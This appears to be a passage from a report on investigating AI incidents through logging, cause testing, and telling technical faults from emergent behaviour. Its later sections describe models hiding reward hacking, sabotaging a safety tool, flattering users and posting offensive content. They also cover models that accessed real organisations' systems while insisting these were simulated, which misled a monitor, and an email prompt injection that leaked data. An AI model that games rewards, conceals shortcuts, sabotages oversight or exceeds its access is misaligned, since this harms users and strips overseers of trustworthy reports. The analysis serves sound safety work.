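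Where the recording happens also matters. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging takes place inside the agent's own software. Fewer systems record traffic at the boundary between the agent and its tools, and only a few do both.

The clinic would need both the calendar's log and the assistant's log. If the calendar code is faulty, the calendar's log shows a rejection while the assistant's log shows that it received a success message. If the code is sound and the assistant gave a false confirmation, both logs show a rejection. An investigator with only the calendar's log could not tell these cases apart. An investigator with only the assistant's log might see "success" and wrongly suppose that the calendar had accepted the booking and later lost it.

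A log can also list an action without enough detail to understand it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database request but not the query or the data that came back. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems commonly keep inputs and outputs but less often keep the model's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. Researchers have built a tool that reconstructs missing reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess about the model, so it belongs with the opinions about cause. Ezell and colleagues would have developers retain, among other items, a description of what the agent was "likely trying to achieve" with each tool request, and that description belongs with the opinions too.

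Automatic logs leave out much of what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and human oversight, which logs of system events do not capture. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a log of an agent's session also lacks the outcome. Somebody at the clinic still has to record that the patient arrived to find no appointment and whether a receptionist was responsible for checking the assistant's bookings.

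### What the AI Act requires and how long records last

The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but does not specify most of their contents. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

The article lists minimum log fields for only one class of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The list does not cover input that led to no match, so if the system fails to recognise somebody it should have, the provider could meet the minimum without keeping the image that would help explain why.

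Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. These duties will start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

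Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker can compromise an agent in small steps, and the earliest logs may be gone before anyone notices. Many companies keep records for much less time. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing by default.

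Suppose the patient asked for her scan a week before the Tuesday appointment, found on the day that the appointment did not exist, waited another three weeks, and complained three days after that. Her complaint would arrive on day 31, and a log of the conversation kept for 30 days would already be gone.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They suggest a longer default for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. For this to work, whoever receives the first complaint needs the power to stop logs from being deleted immediately. Article 73 of the AI Act, as it reads on the European Commission's website, prohibits investigations that alter a system before the authorities are informed. It does not mention routine updates or scheduled deletions,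 either of which could destroy the same evidence.

A retention policy also has to cover a company's AI systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that mid-sized companies often cannot prove that their policies do, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can check both by asking its staff to produce the full record of one ordinary conversation from three months ago.

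### Who may see the record

The clinic's log contains a patient's medical details, so not everyone who needs to know that an incident happened should see the full log. Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into a report from what a company keeps for investigators.

| Material | In the incident report | Kept for investigators on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version or the non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times |
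| System | Exact version, non-sensitive settings and links to public documents | Internal documents and a log of changes to training, code and other components |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do and what access it needs | Each request and reply, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

In serious cases, they would also give investigators secure access to the model itself. Pustozerova and colleagues add a security reason for keeping the report shorter than the log. An attacker might cause an incident at a company that has to report it, hoping the report will reveal trade secrets. Their list of things to document includes authentication tokens, which can work much like passwords. A company would do better to log an identifier for each token, because a thief who stole the log could use any working tokens in it.

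*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can turn the hash back into the data. An investigator who has a copy of a document could use the stored hash to confirm that the model received exactly that version. Without a copy, the hash would reveal almost nothing about a long document. If a message has only a few possible forms, such as the calendar's standard "accepted" and "rejected" replies, an investigator could hash each one and see which matched. Somebody could also find a patient's date of birth this way by trying every date, so a plain hash offers it little protection.

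The record also needs protection from alteration. Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Nian and colleagues rank the defences, starting with no protection and then a log that accepts only additions. Next is a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that any later edit can be detected. The strongest adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without trusting the company's system. At a minimum, neither the agent nor the team whose work is in question should be able to edit the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging, and deployers responsible for configuring it for their own use and protecting the logs.

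Outsiders see far less. Ezell and colleagues found that entries in public incident databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw researchers reported in 2025 that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. From public information, they could tell that Copilot's filters had let the instructions through, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish them from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

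An outside reporter can still save the exact prompt and reply, the time, the product name on the screen and any conversation ID, which may let the company find its own log. The reporter should mark the other fields as unknown and not infer them from the outcome.

### The case against extensive logging

Each extra field takes up storage and staff time, and a detailed log of conversations can do harm if it leaks. European data-protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A clinic that kept every conversation for years to explain a rare false confirmation would put thousands of patients' medical details at risk. The clinic might still not find the explanation, since Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence.

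These objections are good reasons to log selectively. Nian and colleagues consider rules such as "the agent must have approval before it sends an email". They prove that if checking such a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. A company should therefore start from the questions an investigator will ask and record the fields that answer them. Several of the most useful fields, including the model version, sampling settings, serving route and recent changes, usually contain no personal data and take up little space, so a company can keep them for years. It can delete the text of ordinary conversations much sooner.

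This does not fully answer the objection, because nobody can predict every question. Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents combine tools and data while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing. They leave open how much of the activity before and after an incident a company needs to log.

Reconstructing events afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them at the time. Nian and colleagues describe a method of hiding statistical signals in the text that agents generate, so that an investigator can later tell which agent wrote which part. When researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method's attributions were correct only 21 to 25 per cent of the time. The alternatives managed 4 per cent at most, but the method is still too unreliable to decide who was responsible.

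### What it costs to treat a blank as "no"

Some fields will be empty however carefully a company plans, so the reporting rule must define what an empty field means. In an invented example, the exposure is a software change within the day before an incident, and 600 of 1,000 incidents had it. Of those 600, companies recorded the change for only 240 (40 per cent). If the rule counts every other incident as "no recent change", that class contains 760 incidents, of which 360 (47 per cent) are misclassified. Even before anyone judges cause, readers would conclude that 24 per cent of incidents followed a change, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

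The rule also makes companies look better if they keep bad records. If the companies start to record 80 per cent of the changes, the number of incidents with a recent change doubles from 240 to 480, even though nothing else is different. A company that recorded no changes would appear to have had no incidents after a change.

Now suppose the form has a third option, "not recorded", and the companies also checked and wrote "no" in 40 per cent of the 400 cases without a change. The totals are then 240 yes, 160 no and 600 not recorded. Among the 400 incidents with an answer, 60 per cent followed a change, which is the correct share. It is correct only because the companies were equally likely to record an answer whether or not there had been a change. If they had written "no" in 80 per cent of the cases without a change, there would be 320 "no" answers, and the share would fall to 43 per cent.

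The three totals also give a range that does not depend on that assumption. With 240 yes and 160 no, between 240 and 840 of the 1,000 incidents followed a change. The range is wide because most of the evidence is missing, which a form with only "yes" and "no" would have hidden.

"No" has to mean that somebody looked. Nian and colleagues point out that a log may not distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each stage. Similarly, a change log could add an entry every day, even if the entry is "no changes", so that a quiet day does not look like a broken log. Each question about exposure then needs three possible answers:

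- **Yes:** a record shows that the exposure happened.
- **No:** somebody checked a record that would have shown the exposure, and it was not there.
- **Not recorded:** no such record exists, or the person filling in the report cannot see it.

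## Testing for a technical fault

A "yes" in the exposure record, such as an update to the clinic's calendar code the evening before, only shows an investigator where to look. To find out whether the update caused the failure, someone has to remove it and see whether the false confirmations stop.

### The procedure

Investigators should work on a copy of the system, because putting a fault back into the live one would endanger other patients. They then take five steps, in this order:

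1. Reproduce the failure with the saved model version, inputs, settings and tool states, and count how often it occurs.
2. Hold the model fixed and vary the system around it.
3. Roll back recent changes one at a time.
4. Remove the suspected fault and check that the failure stops, then put the fault back and check that the failure returns.
5. State what share of the failures the fault explains.

Reproducing the failure gives the investigator a baseline rate for later comparison. The clinic's engineers got a false confirmation in four of 50 runs, or 8 per cent. If they had seen none, the reason might have been that the copy they tested differed from the system that failed, so they would have needed to compare the two before concluding that nothing was wrong.

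The clinic could vary the surrounding system with two swaps. First, an engineer gives the model the calendar's recorded rejection directly, bypassing the calendar code. If the model still confirms the booking, the failure can happen without faulty code. The engineer then replaces the model with a short script that prints whatever the calendar code returns. If the script prints "booking confirmed" after a rejection, the code is faulty whatever the model does. The same clinic could get both results. A deployer can run these tests without seeing inside the model, as long as the developer still offers the same version.

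Rolling back one change at a time can mislead an investigator if there are several faults. If either of two changes is enough to cause the failure, rolling back only one won't stop it, so neither will appear to be at fault. The investigator should then roll back everything and restore the changes one by one. A failure may also occur only when two changes are both present. Removing either one will stop it, so a report that lists only the first one the engineer tried will be incomplete.

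False confirmations might stop after a repair by coincidence, because the developer also replaced the model that night or because a rare failure happened not to occur. If they return when the developer puts the fault back and stop again when the developer removes it, coincidence is unlikely.

Suppose that 1,000 replayed requests produce 80 false confirmations with the old calendar code and 20 with the corrected code. The share explained by the old code is 60 of the 80, or 75 per cent. A developer that announced "cause found and fixed" would be leaving a quarter of the failures in place. The false confirmation given to the patient who missed her scan might belong to that quarter, and only the logs from her conversation could show whether it did. The shares explained by different faults can add up to more than 100 per cent, because if a failure needs two faults together, removing either one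 prevents every case.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of requests, and each request is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *n* gives the number of trials needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

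Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is rounded up. For small rates, 3 divided by *p* gives nearly the same answer.

| Failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 16% | 18 |
| 8% | 36 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.18% | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% | about 749,000 |

If the request fails 8 per cent of the time, as it did at the clinic, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 43 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Even 36 trials may be too few, because four failures in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 19 per cent. At 2 per cent, the engineer would need 149 trials to have the same chance of seeing a failure as 36 trials give at 8 per cent.

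The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the true failure rate is 0.8 per cent and the tester notices only half of the failures, the tester needs 748 trials instead of 373.

The same numbers apply after a repair. Thirty-six clean runs are good evidence that the rate has fallen below 8 per cent, but not that it has fallen to zero. Detecting a partial improvement takes far more runs. The clinic would need about 550 runs with the repair and 550 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 4 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

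### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the servers and software that run the models.

The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent two days later. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

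At 0.8 per cent, the formula gives 373 trials, but this routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. An engineer who sent 373 messages in one conversation might therefore have reached only the right servers, and would have needed 373 separate conversations. Even those might not have been enough, because 0.8 per cent was the share of requests sent to the wrong server, and some of those probably still got good answers.

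The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese text appeared in English answers. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model chooses each piece of text at random from the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them. Under some conditions, the compiled version of this method dropped the most probable candidate. A patch from December 2024 had been masking the bug. Engineers removed the patch in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, and its removal exposed the bug.

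Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were running. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that commentators pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware.

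The evidence is strongest for the stray characters. They were easy to recognise and did not appear when the same models ran on other companies' cloud platforms, so the models were unlikely to be the cause. For the routing bug, Anthropic counted the misdirected requests but published no figures on how many got worse answers.

The evidence for the compiler bug varied by model. Engineers confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and reduced it to a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. For Opus 3, they had user reports that fitted the bug. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Yet on 9 September Anthropic had stated without qualification on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that what appears to be the same bug affected both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Confidence in a stated cause can fall as an investigation goes on, so an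 incident form should let the writer lower it.

The post-mortem also says that users' problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". Anthropic did not show what share of the complaints the three bugs explained, which it would have needed to do to support the word "alone".

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A second run of complaints in the spring of 2026 led Anthropic to publish *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes more of the testing and attributes the complaints to three changes.

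| Change | In force | Effect | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Answers seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower results in its own tests; users' complaints |
| Software cleared older reasoning after an idle hour, then by mistake on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repeated itself | A bug that engineers found in the code |
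| A system prompt instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

At first Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug that cleared Claude's reasoning harder to reproduce. One affected how an internal server queued messages, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers were in effect testing a different system from the one their users had, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the exact public version.

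The prompt instruction was released on 16 April, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so comparing complaints before and after that date would have mixed the effects of both. The engineers instead removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 by 3 per cent. If a company runs enough evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, but the same drop is less likely to occur by chance in two models. The test showed that the instruction did some harm, but not how many of the complaints it had caused.

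Whether the lower reasoning effort was a technical fault is debatable. The setting did what Anthropic intended, and the company calls it "the wrong tradeoff" rather than a bug. Reversing it would still stop the failure, so readers of the report need to know about the setting, however it is classified on the form.

The dates also allow a test of whether the three changes explain the complaints. Between 10 and 16 April none of the changes was in force, except for users who had not yet installed the repair. If the changes were the cause, complaints should have fallen in those six days and risen again afterwards, but Anthropic's account gives no counts to check this. Anthropic also says it began investigating complaints in early March, and only the first change was early enough to have caused those.

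Users had also reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic "believes" that the reasoning bug was responsible, because it also made the system process the same text again. That wording is suitably careful, since under the report's terms the bug is verified but is only a suspected cause of this problem.

### GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's offensive posts

Rolling back a server setting takes minutes or days, but testing a change made during training may require retraining the model. Developers rarely publish tests of training changes after an incident.

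OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail on the GPT-4o update, after which the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some replies more likely. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

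The company's tests before release had looked good, but none specifically tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though a small group of ordinary users liked it in a trial. Like the update's training, that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both.

OpenAI said that going back to the earlier version gave users more balanced replies. This is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it doesn't identify which part. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. A few days earlier, it had offered a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *30th April 2025*).

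To separate the effects of the three groups of changes, OpenAI would have had to compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination, including none and all three. Testing each change alone would not have been enough, since each had looked beneficial that way. The remedies it announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, such as training and system prompts that discourage flattery, might work whatever the cause was, so their success would not confirm the explanation.

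In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X. On 12 July, xAI publicly blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours and had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The company said it had run ablations and identified the lines responsible. They included instructions to be unafraid of offending people who were "politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering.

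Ablation was an appropriate test, but xAI did not publish failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders cannot judge how much each one mattered. The company also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which removing instructions cannot establish. Many models would become ruder if told to be blunt and match the tone of a hostile thread, but whether they would praise Hitler probably depends on what they learned in training. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions to a different model.

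### A penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers.

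The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They are from a small training run that Google did not use for any production model. During the run, words about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

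The 61 per cent fall does not by itself show that the penalty worked, because the model may mostly have used fewer telltale words. As a rough guide, if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the suspicious features, from 100 to 126, the ones the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The ones it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or only about 10 per cent.

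Google also had a comparison run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Removing that access is equivalent to removing the fault, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. However, the runs were comparable but not identical, and the passage doesn't report the share of silent shortcuts in the comparison run, so the evidence that the penalty caused the rise in silent shortcuts is less direct.

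"Technical fault" and "emergent behaviour" would each describe only part of this case. The misplaced penalty was a defect in the training set-up, and an engineer could correct it. But the model was already taking shortcuts at the start of the run, and mentioned most of them. Nobody had asked it to take them, and a penalty for shortcuts is unlikely to be why they became more common. If a developer ticked "technical fault" and corrected the penalty, readers might think the shortcuts would stop, but the model would probably keep taking them and discuss them openly again. Ticking "emergent behaviour" would leave out a mistake that the developer could have prevented.

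Correcting the penalty also would not repair a model already trained with it. The habit of silence would be in the model's weights, and the developer would have to retrain the model or train the habit out. Swapping the model's servers and prompts would not reveal the fault either, so an investigator also needs the training records.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the written reasoning to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", meaning this written reasoning.) The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It could have taught these models to hide things, but we would need a comparison run to find out whether it did.

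### Trigger, mechanism and contributing conditions

A report can describe such cases more accurately if it divides the cause into three parts. The trigger is the event or change that set off the failure, and the mechanism is how it did so. Contributing conditions are those that were already present and made the failure possible, more likely or harder to notice. The writer gives each part its own cause status, because an investigator may have verified the trigger while still guessing at the mechanism.

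The table applies this to five of the failures, judging the triggers and mechanisms by the evidence that the companies published.

| Failure | Trigger | Mechanism | Contributing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5's poorer answers, 2025 | Removal of the old patch (verified) | The compiled code dropped the most probable candidate (verified) | Certain server workloads; evaluations that were not sensitive enough |
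| Claude Code's forgetfulness, 2026 | The software change of 26 March (verified) | The software deleted earlier reasoning on every turn (verified) | A session left idle for an hour; experiments that hid the bug from staff |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | The April update (verified) | New reward signals weakened the main one (suspected) | No test for sycophancy |
| Grok's offensive posts, 2025 | An update that added old instructions (probable) | Grok followed them and matched hostile threads (probable) | Extremist posts in the threads; possibly habits from training |
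| The Gemini run's silent shortcuts | The penalty on written reasoning (probable) | Training discouraged mentioning shortcuts more than taking them (probable) | Scoring that shortcuts could satisfy |

For the young private in Myers's first case, the bursting shells would be the trigger, his poor sleep would be a contributing condition, and the mechanism would be undetermined.

What counts as a trigger is partly a matter of convention. A writer can use timing as a guide, since a trigger happens at a particular moment and a condition is already there. But it also depends on which failure the report is meant to explain. If a model like the one in Google's run cheated on a customer's task and did not mention it, the misplaced penalty would be the probable trigger for the silence. For the cheating, the penalty would at most be a contributing condition, because it made the cheating harder to notice.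 The writer should therefore name the failure first, fill in the three parts for that failure alone, and give the other failure its own entry.

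## What to write when no fault is found

Some investigations end with nothing to put under "trigger". The clinic's engineers might replay the failing request, swap the components and roll back every recent change, and still get false confirmations from code that looks sound. A "no fault found" result depends as much on the quality of the search as on the system, so it doesn't by itself justify writing "emergent behaviour".

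### How much a failed search tells you

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 incidents, a technical fault caused 500. If investigators find 70 per cent of the faults and never report one that does not exist, they write "no fault found" in 650 cases, made up of the 150 where they missed a fault and the 500 that had none. A fault was present in 23 per cent of those 650 cases. If they find only 30 per cent of the faults, they miss 350 and write "no fault found" in 850 cases, and a fault was present in 41 per cent of them.

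In general, if *p* is the chance of a fault before the search and *d* is the share of faults the search would find, the chance that a fault remains after a negative result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Chance of a fault before the search | Search finds 30% of faults | Search finds 70% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 55% | 17% |

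If an update went out the evening before the failure, the bottom row may apply. In that row, a fault is still more likely than not even after a fairly good search finds nothing.

Some of the 500 incidents without a fault might have come from a user's mistake, or from instructions an attacker planted in a document, rather than from emergent behaviour.

Most companies do not know what share of faults their investigators find, but they can estimate it by planting known faults in a copy of the system and asking engineers who do not know about them to investigate. If the engineers find 14 of 20, the estimate is 70 per cent, though with so few trials the true share could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. If there was an even chance of a fault before an investigation, the chance that there is one after the investigators find nothing is between 11 and 35 per cent. The true chance is probably nearer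 the top of that range, because people plant the kinds of fault they can think of, which are also the kinds investigators look for.

A second search helps less if the second team uses the same logs and tests as the first, because it will tend to miss the same faults. Two independent searches that each find 70 per cent of faults would together leave an 8 per cent chance of a missed fault.

The share of faults found also depends on what the investigator can see. A deployer has almost no chance of finding a fault in training. If half of the possible faults lie there, a deployer that finds 90 per cent of the others finds 45 per cent overall, and when it finds nothing, there is still a 35 per cent chance of a fault. The same finding from a developer who had examined the training records would be much stronger evidence that there was no fault.

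### What counts as evidence for emergent behaviour

A behaviour that the model learned in training should recur when the prompt, tools and servers change, appear in other systems that use the same weights, and become more or less frequent when the training changes. The clinic could look for the first two signs by giving the model the calendar's rejection directly, 500 times in each of several setups. The results here are invented.

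| Arrangement | False confirmations in 500 runs |
|---|---|
| The clinic's model on its usual servers | 40 |
| The same model on another company's servers | 38 |
| The same model with a different prompt and booking program | 33 |
| The previous version of the model on the usual servers | 3 |

The rate drops sharply when the weights change but barely moves when everything around the model changes. By contrast, the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers in 2025 depended on Anthropic's servers, not on the models.

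This pattern would be good evidence that the model learned to give false confirmations, but not that the behaviour is emergent in the full sense, because a training fault would produce the same pattern. If reviewers had mislabelled a batch of examples, the resulting habit would also be in the weights and appear wherever they were used. "Emergent" combines a positive finding, that the model acquired the behaviour in training, with a negative one, that nobody can trace it to a single defect. The calculation above applies to the negative finding. A writer should therefore report the two separately, for example "learned in training: probable" and "defect in training: none found; the developer has not yet searched the data".

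The signs can also be missing when the behaviour is real, because a model may learn to do something only under particular conditions. Several experiments since 2025 show that these conditions can be narrow.

### Experiments that produced misbehaviour nobody had asked for

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o brief further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, people or AI. Yet when asked unrelated, open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

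The comparison models help narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code and did not become broadly misaligned. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user requested it for a computer security class, and that model did not become broadly misaligned either. So the insecure code was not enough by itself, and what the exchange implied about the assistant seems to have mattered.

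In another version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular trigger phrase. After training, the model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it. An investigator who replayed an incident without the phrase could run thousands of trials and never see the misaligned behaviour.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found the effect in three families of open models, some of them very small. The training data was bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports instead of code, and misalignment rates reached 40 per cent. Because the effect recurs in these models, it is hard to blame on a peculiarity of GPT-4o or of OpenAI's servers.

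These researchers had chosen the harmful data themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study closer to ordinary development, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The team gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to allow such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores worsened on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. In one test the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety tool that detects reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

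Two further results are relevant to recognising a learned behaviour. After the team gave the model the usual safety training with chat-style conversations, it behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in some agent tasks. A tester who tried only conversations would have concluded that the problem had gone. The team also told the model, during training, that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the insecure code, changing how the training framed an act changed how the model behaved elsewhere.

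Anthropic has since tried a version without the instructive documents, training a model on 80 real training environments that its researchers knew were open to cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In a simulated task that could be completed only by attacking an outside company, this model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, according to a later Anthropic post, and none of the eight production models attacked.

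In each of these experiments the behaviour was emergent in the everyday sense, since nobody had specified sabotage or talk of enslaving humans. But by the definition used for incident reports, several also involved a technical fault, because removing the bad data or the hackable tasks would have prevented the behaviour. The right label would have depended on who was investigating. The researchers could identify the fault because they had trained the comparison models, but an outsider who examined one of these models without knowing its training history would have found no fault and reasonably written "emergent".

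### A cause that became visible, and the limits of looking inside

When Betley and colleagues published their results in February 2025, nobody could identify anything inside the model that linked insecure code to hostile answers. Four months later, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate "features", many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, and compared how active the features were before and after the harmful fine-tuning. One feature that became much more active usually responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

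They then tested whether the feature affected the model's answers. Raising its activity in the original model produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the misaligned model reduced them. This is the same kind of evidence as one gets from removing a suspected fault and putting it back. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also restored its good behaviour.

An honest report in February would have listed the mechanism as undetermined. By June, "probable" would have been fair, though the model had not changed. But the OpenAI team had the unusual advantage of knowing which training had caused the behaviour and having the model from before and after it. An investigator who starts from an incident has neither that knowledge nor both versions of the model, and may not know which of many training changes to compare.

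Newer tools can be used on a single model. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, a method it calls natural language autoencoders. After the incidents of 2026, researchers applied this method to the record of Claude Mythos 5, which had kept writing that the real systems around it were simulated. According to Anthropic, in 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation (19 per cent), the translation contained a signal that the systems were real. That might mean the model's written reasoning did not match its internal state. But the translations can also include invented details, and Anthropic treated the result as weak support for other evidence.

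Even an accurate translation can be hard to interpret. The researchers also applied the tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its surroundings as simulated. In 103 of them (4 per cent), the translation suggested that the model was making excuses to continue. But the model was writing an argument that nothing was real, so the translation may only have described that text. Anthropic is less certain of such readings than of the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, partly because the readings depend on details of the method. A report could cite such a reading in support of "suspected". For anything stronger, it would need an experiment showing that the behaviour changes when the supposed cause is changed. If the tool finds nothing, that is another negative result from a search with an unknown miss rate.

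The model's written reasoning has a similar weakness. Anthropic checked whether one of its existing monitors would have caught Mythos 5's conduct. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50 per cent without it. The model's repeated statements that nothing was real had persuaded the monitor too.

### How Anthropic explained its incidents of 2026

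On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake in the test environments, which an outside partner had built, had left one open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) But the company also said that Mythos 5 had gone to greater lengths than it should have, and that the line between the two kinds of failure was not sharp.

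The configuration error was a technical fault by any standard. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. But the July account also said the models had believed that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. Its main evidence was that they had written this in their reasoning.

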